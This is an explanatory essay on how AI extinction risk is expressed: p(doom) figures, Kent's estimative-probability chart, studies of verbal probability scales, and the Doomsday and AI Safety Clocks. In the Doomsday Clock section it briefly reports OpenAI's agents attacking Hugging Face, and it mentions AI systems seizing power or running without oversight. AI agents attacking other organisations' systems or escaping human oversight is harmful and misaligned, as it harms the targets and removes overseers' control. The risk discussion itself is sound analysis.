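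NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster. Engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, that the risk was about 1 in 100. They had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that planners often have to work with rough estimates from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice.

The engineers' rough figure turned out to be good. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles. If the risk per mission had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

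The shuttle example is a strong argument against the view that judgment is worthless without statistics, but it is less helpful for AI. The shuttle's engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, as Price acknowledges, while nobody has designed a superintelligence yet. Later flights also gave NASA a chance to find out who was right.

Price adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. Critics say this would lead to paralysis, since anyone could block anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome with a tiny probability. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say those numbers have no basis, so this reply won't persuade them.

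### Whether refusing a number hides a low one

A government that decides against restricting AI is acting as if the risk doesn't justify restrictions, even if no official has ever written down a percentage. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they have a low number in mind. The two argue that nobody can estimate the risk, yet they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions would be unnecessary if the forecasts are too poor to justify them. The reader also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and thought the policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

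There are other hints. When Lina Khan called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that an optimist's figure would be around 0.015%. They also decline to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the people who want restrictions have to prove their case.

This last point suggests a better defence than denying that they have a number. A judge who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should still acquit if the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal doesn't mean the judge believes the defendant is innocent. Similarly, someone could be quite worried about AI and still think the case for restricting it doesn't meet the standard a free society should require.

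Price uses the same legal comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. With AI, Price thinks the worse mistake is to ignore a real danger, so the burden should fall on those who dismiss it. Both sides agree that the standard of proof should depend on which error would be worse, but they disagree about which one that is, and a more accurate p(doom) wouldn't settle it.

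Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, argued that these probabilities are useless for policy because AI risk has no natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the risk if nobody tries to deflect it, and you can then ask how much a deflection mission would help. But AI companies already try to make their systems do what people want, as part of building a product that sells. A forecaster could partly avoid this problem by comparing two specific policies, but would then have to estimate the difference between two very uncertain numbers.

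People do act on such differences without claiming to know the total. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he was unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This holds whether the total risk is 1% or 50%, so he doesn't need a p(doom). But the 0.1% is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that mathematicians could achieve it.

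Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to deny that a median of 5% deserves the authority of an insurer's accident rate. Forecasters can't show where the number comes from, and a good record on other questions hasn't helped anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents are right that this leaves the risk uncertain, which doesn't make it small, and that officials will have to act on somebody's judgment anyway.

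### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to avoid percentages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay on AI's likely effects published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they write, "We have not tried to quantify probabilities". But they say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, which is a loose probability judgment, since half the probability lies on either side of a median. That judgment is also compatible with a substantial chance of disaster. Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, could still expect a median outcome in which everyone survives.

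Narayanan and Kapoor now want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, lists protecting democratic institutions, preparing technical defences and monitoring risks among the measures. Many of these would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's life, so a government could adopt them without first agreeing on a p(doom).

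A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answers a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far but expects AI to become dangerous quickly in areas such as hacking and biology. The critic wants governments to be able to restrict what companies release. The essay defends resilience instead, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. Better vaccines and more secure software would help against people who misuse AI. It is much less clear that they would stop a superintelligence nobody could control, so a government that relied on resilience alone would still be betting that no such system is coming soon.

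## Sherman Kent's "serious possibility": the case for numbers over words

Government forecasters who won't give a percentage usually describe the chances in words. In March 1951 a US intelligence report considered whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with Stalin three years earlier. It concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian at the CIA who helped produce the report, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the agency's classified journal.

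A few days after the report appeared, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording. Each had a different figure in mind, from about 20% to about 80%.

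The confusion inside the Board disturbed Kent more than the confusion at the State Department. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and the report was the 29th in its series. The Board might have spent five months agreeing on phrases without agreeing on what they meant.

The attack never came, but that doesn't settle who was right. The member who put the chance of an attack at 20% had given this outcome an 80% chance, and the member who said 80% had given it 20%, so the evidence favours the first estimate by only four to one. But if they had all written down a number before publishing, they would have discovered that they disagreed and could have argued about why.

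Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe a misunderstanding with worse consequences. In 1961 the heads of the US armed forces thought a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought people would read it as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

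### Kent's chart and the "poets"

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, set out to give each phrase a fixed meaning. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to them, but decided that their information was too poor for such fine distinctions. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had five steps between impossibility and certainty:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
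| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved the word "possible" for important things that were neither certain nor impossible, but whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted writers never to strengthen or weaken the word, which ruled out "serious possibility". He liked the definition some statisticians use, "non-zero probability". Wikipedia similarly lists Sam Altman's and Demis Hassabis's p(doom) as "more than 0%". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think p(doom) figures have no basis, could accept "possible" in this sense without accepting any percentage.

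Kent wrote that the people who commissioned estimates seldom let an analyst say that something was impossible to estimate. They asked what he was paid for, or threatened to go to someone who knew less. Kent's office once had to produce tables about weapons that didn't exist yet. In case the tables got separated from the text, it printed a warning across them in red that forbade any use of the numbers without the accompanying cautions, whereas lists of p(doom) figures carry no such warning.

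Some of Kent's colleagues pinned the chart to their walls, and a few wanted it printed inside the back cover of every report. Others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets", which he admitted wasn't a compliment, and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases like "may well" so they could hint at odds when the evidence was too weak for "probably", which Kent considered fudging.

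But he conceded that the poets had one very good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of a word however carefully the writer chose it. He gave up trying to get everyone to agree on a vocabulary, and a later CIA note on his essay says that his efforts "did not prevail". His idea later gained ground, however, and US intelligence guidelines now assign a probability range to each of seven degrees of likelihood.

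### How people read "very unlikely"

Some evidence for the poets' argument already existed in 1964. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion to Kent's essay, reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases.

Psychologists have since tested a scale much like Kent's, used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. In the IPCC's 2007 report, "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One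 group saw only the words. A second could also look up the official scale at any time. Two more saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence.

When the sentences had no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range, although about half of these readers had access to the scale. Adding numbers to the sentences cut this to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, and that of "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

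People read "very unlikely" as a surprisingly high one chance in three, perhaps partly because of how the sentences were worded. One stated that it was very unlikely that heatwaves and heavy rain "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative that could easily confuse a reader. Printed numerical ranges also helped less than one might hope, since many people still gave answers outside them.

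The same pattern appears outside Illinois and in languages other than English. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings and made them more consistent across languages.

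*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the US intelligence scale on 924 people. Only putting the numerical range in brackets after each phrase made a substantial difference. Interpretations then matched the scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% for people who saw no numbers. So the chart inside the back cover would probably have done little to help Kent's readers.

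The official meanings differ from the everyday ones. Budescu and colleagues set new boundaries for the IPCC's phrases based on how Americans use them. About 40% of British and Australian interpretations fitted these boundaries, compared with 26% for the official ones. Medicine has the same problem. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies in which people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. European drug regulators use the word for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

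Official scales don't agree with one another either. Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15% would be "very unlikely" in a US intelligence report and "unlikely" in an IPCC one. It falls in a gap on Kent's chart, where "almost certainly not" stops at 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. An intelligence report could correctly call a 15% chance of human extinction "very unlikely", and many readers would be as surprised by the number as the State Department official was.

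Phrases can also suggest an attitude. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. When an outcome was described as "unlikely", people thought there was less scientific agreement behind it than when it was said to have "a small probability". Kent had similarly written that calling an important event "improbable" when it has a 30% chance will probably sound more negative than the writer intends.

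The same choice of wording comes up with AI, though these experiments weren't about it. "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" and "there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" could both express a 10% estimate, but the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning. Giving the number doesn't entirely remove the problem, since a speaker can still say "only 10%" or "a full 10%".

### What rounding costs

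Forecasters can use numbers to state exactly what they believe, but that precision isn't useful if the difference between their 60% and 70% is just noise, as many analysts suspect it is. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words by saying that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which volunteers gave the percentage chance of events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

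Suppose an event has a 5% chance and a forecaster says so. On a scale with two categories, that forecast becomes 25%, and the expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.0875, which is 84% worse. With seven equal categories, the forecast becomes about 7%, and the score is 1% worse than the original.

The average losses in the real data were:

| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
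| Two categories, like saying only "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three categories, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| The seven categories in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores started close to zero. A few questions also pulled up the average, and the median loss with two categories was 142%. Still, the most accurate forecasters lost the most, so a crude scale discards the most valuable information.

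In the bottom row, ordinary forecasters lost less than 1% when each percentage was replaced with one of seven well-defined phrases. The results are strong evidence against scales with two or three steps, and only weak evidence that most people need to choose between 13% and 15%. But the calculation assumes that the reader knows each phrase's range and takes the middle of it. Budescu's readers often didn't, so real reports that rely on words would lose more.

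Kent's poets could probably have learned to use numbers. Once Friedman and colleagues controlled for people's overall accuracy, neither education nor numeracy predicted who benefited from finer distinctions in probability. An hour's training in probability did help, as did working in a team.

However, putting estimates into numbers may make the people producing them more overconfident. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But participants who produced estimates became more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if their estimates were less accurate.

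The results for low probabilities matter most for p(doom), since the median AI researcher's answer in the 2023 survey was 5%. For forecasts of up to 14%, rounding everything to about 7% improved the whole group's median score by 0.5% and worsened its average by 3.4%, but it worsened the superforecasters' average by 86%. Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but the gains evidently depend on who is forecasting. The difference between 2% and 12% is informative when it comes from a superforecaster but may not be when it comes from most other people, and most of the people famous for their p(doom) have no comparable forecasting record.

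### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts might also avoid percentages and ranges because they fear that people will trust them less if they sound unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether people do in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact either as a plain figure or with a sign of uncertainty, such as a numerical range or a verbal warning. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the warning was in words.

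In the 11 studies reported in Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), 4,806 participants received advice before predicting an uncertain event, such as the result of a game. They thought less of advisers who sounded unsure of themselves, for example by saying "I'm not sure" before giving the advice. But they didn't think less of advice because it contained a range or a probability, such as "there's a 70% chance."

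If this carries over to AI, Geoffrey Hinton loses little trust by giving a range of 10–20%, and rather more by adding that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. That would be unfortunate, because listeners learn from the second remark how little evidence is behind the range.

This evidence may not carry over to p(doom), because the 2020 experiments were about uncertain facts and the advice studies were about events with ordinary, checkable outcomes, unlike extinction. Critics such as Jake Gold also have a different worry, that the public will trust an expert's p(doom) too much. Neither set of experiments tested whether a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

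### When two experts both say "high risk"

Defenders of p(doom) on LessWrong make essentially Kent's argument. Two experts may both call the risk from AI "high" when one means 5% and the other means 90%. Both uses are reasonable, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is far more than people would accept from a power station. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* makes the same point about optimists, one of whom may mean a p(doom) below 1% and another below 20%.

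In odds, 5% is 1 to 19 and 90% is 9 to 1, a 171-fold difference. The highest and lowest figures on Kent's Board differed 16-fold in odds. Liron Shapira asks for a number on Doom Debates because it makes such a gap immediately visible.

Critics on the forum reply that everybody knows "I'm worried about AI" is vague, whereas people treat "my p(doom) is 40%" as a clear statement even when they have different events in mind. But people don't always recognize vague wording. Kent's colleagues didn't know that "serious possibility" was vague until he asked them. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else understands a phrase as they do. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that people differ in how they interpret a word but that each person is fairly consistent, which may be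 why the illusion persists.

The second part is a better objection. The 1951 report left out the odds but named the event, the country and the year. Isaac King complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that a bare p(doom) gives the odds and almost nothing else. Two people who both say 40% could disagree as much as Kent's colleagues did, with just as little reason to suspect it.

Budescu and colleagues ran into the same problem with climate forecasts. One of their sentences concerned a "large abrupt transition" in an ocean current, and readers may disagree about what counts as large or abrupt as well as about what "very unlikely" means. "Doom" is much less definite than that transition. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining events as precisely as possible and using probabilities mainly for unambiguous ones.

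The experiments on wording give good reason for a researcher to say there is "a 15% chance that AI will kill more than half of humanity by 2050" rather than "a serious risk", because listeners will get a better idea of what the researcher believes. This is true even if the belief is poorly founded. If the Board member who meant 80% had said so in 1951, the others would have learned what he thought, even though no attack followed.

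The research on rounding doesn't show that the 15% is more accurate than a vaguer statement. People in the Good Judgment Project made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. The end of this century is about 27,000 days away, some 350 times as long. Friedman and colleagues found that precision still helped on the longer-range questions in their data, but none of those took many years to resolve. Nobody can repeat their test on p(doom) to measure how much accuracy the published figures would lose if rounded, because a Brier score requires an outcome.

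Short-range questions about AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, are much more like those in the tournament. A forecaster who answers one with "likely" when they mean 85% is probably throwing away information that readers could use.

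## The Doomsday Clock and other single-figure warnings

A warning can use a number without stating a probability. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Since 27 January 2026 it has read 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, last reviewed in October, still gives that time. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) says the next announcement is expected in January.

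### A magazine cover

The Clock belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in Chicago in 1945 by scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb. Two years later they turned their newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, drew a clock to convey how urgent the scientists thought the problem was. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The design was cheap to reuse, since each issue needed only a new colour. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told a University of Chicago podcast in 2020 that Langsdorf's daughters used to pick the colour.

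The time first reflected events in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes. Rabinowitch chose every setting until his death in 1973, drawing on conversations with scientists and policy experts around the world. The Science and Security Board does it now. (The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page dates the board's present form to 2008, so its predecessor presumably chose the times in between.)

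The board has 18 members, who meet twice a year and consult a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. They have no formula for setting the Clock. Bronson said they ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than it was a year earlier, and than in all the Clock's other years. They also ask "what time best conveys the message that we're trying to get out there". In 2020 they considered moving the hand by 10 seconds but chose 20, because the change seemed more important than that.

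A forecaster would set the Doomsday Clock by comparing one year's danger with another's, but choosing the time that best conveys a message is campaigning. A scientist who inflated their p(doom) to get attention would be lying. The Bulletin wasn't lying when it chose a time to convey its message, because the clock has no true time to misreport.

AI is one of several dangers behind the clock's current setting. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) treats it mostly as a threat because it makes other dangers worse. People might use it to design pathogens, armed forces are adopting it, and it spreads disinformation. A longer companion text, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), warns that relying too heavily on opaque AI in nuclear command would be dangerous even if a human always made the final decision. Neither text discusses AI systems taking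 power for themselves, which many people with a high p(doom) fear most. The board wrote both before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it hasn't moved the hand since.

### No move for Cuba

The Bulletin has moved the hand 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. These are some of the settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's eye |
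| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic bomb |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean bomb test; climate change considered for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and lack of action on climate change |
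| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of arms-control treaties, climate change, disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | More aggressive great powers and a "failure of leadership" |

The table has no entry for October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, and its next move was away from midnight. Anyone who knew the Cold War only from the Clock would conclude that the danger in those years was moderate and falling.

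People at the Bulletin didn't see it that way at the time. Harrison Brown began writing a guest editorial for the magazine on 24 October, at the height of the crisis (Wargowski 2022, *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette*). He was on a plane and thought the world could end before it landed, Bronson says in a Guardian report carried by Slashdot (*Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*).

Fifty years later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) said that the Clock had not moved because it captures trends and allows for leaders' ability to respond sensibly to a crisis. The missile crisis lasted only a few weeks and led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and to the test ban treaty. Rabinowitch had similarly said that the Clock was meant to show the level of continuous danger and was "not a gauge to register the ups and downs" of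 international politics. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) accepts that the crisis was too quick for the Clock, and notes that nobody at the Bulletin could have known about some of the crisis's most dangerous moments.

These are fair excuses, but an indicator that ignores crises could miss most of the risk. The astronomer Martin Rees, one of the Bulletin's sponsors, recalls in the 2012 collection that President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of nuclear war at "somewhere between one-in-three and even". A steady risk of 1% a year would take about 40 years to add up to a one in three chance of war, so if Kennedy was roughly right, a couple of weeks in 1962 were as dangerous as four decades of ordinary tension.

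The Clock's settings for the 1960s as a whole are also puzzling. Airminded's *Five to* (2007), a post on a history blog, points out that by the Clock the decade was the safest period before the 1990s. But the Soviet Union had very few long-range nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when the hand stood at two or three minutes to midnight, and a serious two-way nuclear war became possible only in the 1960s. The early settings make more sense if Rabinowitch was judging where the arms race was heading rather than how likely war was that year.

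### Back to 17 minutes

The Bulletin has moved the hand away from midnight eight times, which it would not have done if it wanted only to frighten people. The largest of these moves came in 1991, when Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a treaty that made deep cuts to their arsenals. They also took most of their missiles and bombers off hair-trigger alert. The Bulletin moved the hand back by seven minutes, to 17 minutes before midnight. More than 40,000 nuclear weapons still existed four years later, but few people would deny that an all-out war had become less likely. The 1991 move is the best evidence that the settings track danger at least roughly.

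Five of the eight moves away from midnight followed arms-control treaties. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Bronson said that such agreements tend to move the Clock back, as do changes in how armed forces deploy their weapons. This pattern could mean that treaties reduce danger or that the Bulletin wants to reward leaders for signing them.

The setting for 2010 looks more like a reward. The Bulletin moved the hand from five minutes before midnight to six after a climate conference in Copenhagen, while Washington and Moscow were still negotiating a new nuclear treaty. Unfinished talks are weak evidence that the world has become safer, but a good reason to encourage the negotiators. Two years later, it moved the hand forward again.

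### Counting in seconds

In January 2020 the board moved the hand from two minutes before midnight to 100 seconds. The Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock Now Closer to Midnight Than Ever in Its History* (Spinazze, 2020), says the time was now given in seconds "to underscore the need for action". The Associated Press's *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) says instead that the group wanted to address rapid global changes. Neither reason involves an improvement in the board's ability to measure danger.

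The clock was also running out of room. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* criticizes Langsdorf's choice of seven minutes to midnight because it let later boards move the hand a long way back but only a little way forward. By 2018 only two minutes were left. Counting in seconds lets the board keep warning that things are getting worse without reaching midnight, much as Roman Yampolskiy can keep adding nines to a p(doom) without reaching 100%.

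In 2025 the board moved the hand by one second and said that even so small a move should be taken as a sign of "extreme danger". At most, the settings rank years from safer to more dangerous, without measuring how much the danger differs between them. If each second represented the same amount of danger, the seven-minute move in 1991 would have been 420 times as important as the 2025 one, which the board obviously didn't mean.

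Even the ranking is doubtful over long periods. In 1953 Rabinowitch was thinking about nuclear war, while today's board also considers climate change, biological threats and AI. The claim that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever therefore partly reflects a longer list of catastrophes. Midnight has also become hard to define, a problem it shares with "doom". Bronson said it was easy to define when it meant an exchange of nuclear weapons, but that it is much harder to say what midnight looks like for the climate.

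The board's response to the war in Ukraine shows how much discretion it has. It can move the hand at any time, but chose not to when Russia invaded in February 2022, because members felt they had already accounted for the rising tension. The following January they moved it forward by 10 seconds, largely because of the war.

### Whether it is a forecast

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the Clock "a metaphor, a reminder of the perils we must address" in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). When Rabinowitch first moved the hand in 1949, the magazine said it was not advising Americans "that doomsday is near", but that they had reason to be deeply alarmed.

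The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists hasn't always been so careful. In 1953 it wrote that after "only a few more swings of the pendulum" atomic explosions would strike midnight for Western civilisation, which sounds very much like a forecast, and a wrong one. In the mid-2010s the board twice called the probability of global catastrophe "very high" without stating the odds, as Sherman Kent would have wanted it to. The 2026 statement describes the Clock as an "indicator" of the world's vulnerability, and the Bulletin's *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017) calls it an "arbiter of the planet's health and safety". Both terms suggest that the Clock is based on a measurement.

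Scientific American's writer objects to the Clock's "faux precision", since it doesn't measure anything. Gizmodo calls it "a metaphor, not a measurement", which is close to what the Bulletin itself says, and adds that its meaning has become so diffuse that the reading is of little use. The psychologist Steven Pinker has called it a political stunt. He points out that the hand was further from midnight during the Cuban crisis than in 2007, a much calmer year. That comparison is a strong argument against using the Clock as a gauge. He also cites Rabinowitch's remark that the aim was to frighten people into being rational. This is a weaker argument, because people can also want to frighten others about a real danger, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he "decided to shout fire" about AI.

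Pinker also thinks that constant talk of doom makes people give up. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes his main evidence, a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looks so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". But the survey didn't test whether warnings had caused either belief, and a majority among pessimists means little without the figure for everyone else. People who focus on looking after their families can also vote for arms control.

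A Bulletin representative told The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* that, besides announcing a time, the Bulletin tries to explain which policies would move the hand back. The representative admitted that some people may become too scared and depressed to do anything. Nobody appears to have tested how many do. It wouldn't be hard to give some people the January announcement and others the same statement without the Clock, then compare the two groups' willingness to write to a politician.

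### Five colours and another clock

The US government tried a similar idea after the attacks of September 2001. From March 2002 it published the national risk of terrorism as one of five colours, from green for low to red for severe. In the nine years the system was in use, the level never fell below yellow, the middle colour.

A review panel reported in 2009 that the public was indifferent to the colour-coded alert system at best and had lost confidence in it at worst. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, announced in January 2011 that the department would drop the colours because they had often given people little practical information. Under the system that replaced them that April, officials would issue an alert only about a credible threat, describe the threat as far as they could, say what people should do, and give the alert an expiry date.

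The complaint that a warning lacks practical information also applies to p(doom), since a listener who hears "10%" learns nothing about what to do. It applies less to the Doomsday Clock, because the Bulletin publishes its requests for action along with the time. But the Clock may be losing its effect, because it has stood at two minutes to midnight or closer since 2018, and people have little reason to pay attention to a warning that is always near its maximum.

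The second clock, the AI Safety Clock, covers only AI. IMD, a Swiss business school, launched it in September 2024. On its *AI Safety Clock* page, IMD says the clock evaluates the risk of "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", which it defines as autonomous AI that operates without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The school assesses how sophisticated AI systems are, how autonomously they work, and what they can execute, then expresses its judgment as minutes to midnight.

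IMD's clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. A year later it stood at 20, after a four-minute move that was its largest up to then (IMD, 2025). In March 2026 the school moved it to 18 minutes, citing better language models, autonomous agents, and the use of AI in critical infrastructure and military systems (IMD, 2026). It was still at 18 minutes at the start of September.

Arithmetic on these numbers is misleading, though a clock face encourages it. The AI Safety Clock advanced 11 minutes in its first 18 months and at that rate would reach midnight in the summer of 2028, but the date means nothing because the hand doesn't move at a constant speed. The difference between its current 18 minutes to midnight and the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds is also meaningless, because the two organisations use unrelated scales. IMD's midnight isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since an AI system without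 oversight that *could* cause significant harm might exist for years without killing anyone.

### Minutes and percentages

The Doomsday Clock and p(doom) both compress a complicated opinion about the future into one figure, but they differ in almost every other way:

| | Doomsday Clock | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | One organisation | Anyone |
| What the figure is | A position on a symbolic scale | A probability |
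| Dangers covered | All the main human-made ones | AI |
| Reasons | A public statement with each setting | Often none |
| Purpose | To warn people and prompt governments to act | To state a belief, start a conversation, warn people or show which side one is on |

Because p(doom) is a probability, people can use it to argue about whether a risk is worth taking. Rees does this with Kennedy's odds, writing that he wouldn't have accepted a one in three chance of nuclear war, or even one in six, if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Someone else might accept one in six but not one in three. People can't argue this way about "seven minutes to midnight", because it doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

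Probabilities can also contradict one another or prove inaccurate, but no event short of catastrophe could count against setting the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize p(doom) as a badly founded estimate. That criticism doesn't apply to the Bulletin's figure, but only because the figure doesn't estimate anything.

Changes in the Doomsday Clock are easier to interpret than changes in a list's average p(doom) because one organisation sets the Clock. When the hand moves, readers know that the organisation has become more or less worried, and they can look up why. A rise in the average p(doom) may mean that people have changed their minds, or only that the list has gained a few pessimists. The Bulletin's membership and subject matter have changed too, but slowly, so comparing one year with the next is reasonably safe.

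In its 2026 Clock statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss how their armed forces use AI, particularly in nuclear command, and calls for international cooperation to stop people from using AI to create biological threats. One commenter on Isaac King's post against p(doom) complained that the phrase comes with no such requests. The commenter argued that because p(doom) doesn't depend on what people do about AI, it sounds like a constant of nature and makes the listener feel helpless.

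Another commenter on the same post argued that the Clock worked because everyone understood it as an appeal to politicians to reverse course, not because anyone accepted it as a valid probability. On this view, replacing p(doom) with more careful probabilities won't persuade people, and researchers would do better to explain how a particular development raises or lowers the risk.

The commenter is probably right about how most people understand the Clock. Few people ask why it is set at 85 seconds rather than 95, but Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" set off two weeks of argument about where the number came from. People tend to ask whether a percentage is true, even when the speaker mainly wants them to act.

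It is less clear that the Clock worked. It is famous, but the Bulletin's own history credits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to Reagan, Gorbachev and public protest in Western Europe, and doesn't mention the Clock as a cause. More recently, the Bulletin's 2026 statement says that the major powers did not heed the previous year's warning and became more aggressive.

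## Economic models that need an overall probability

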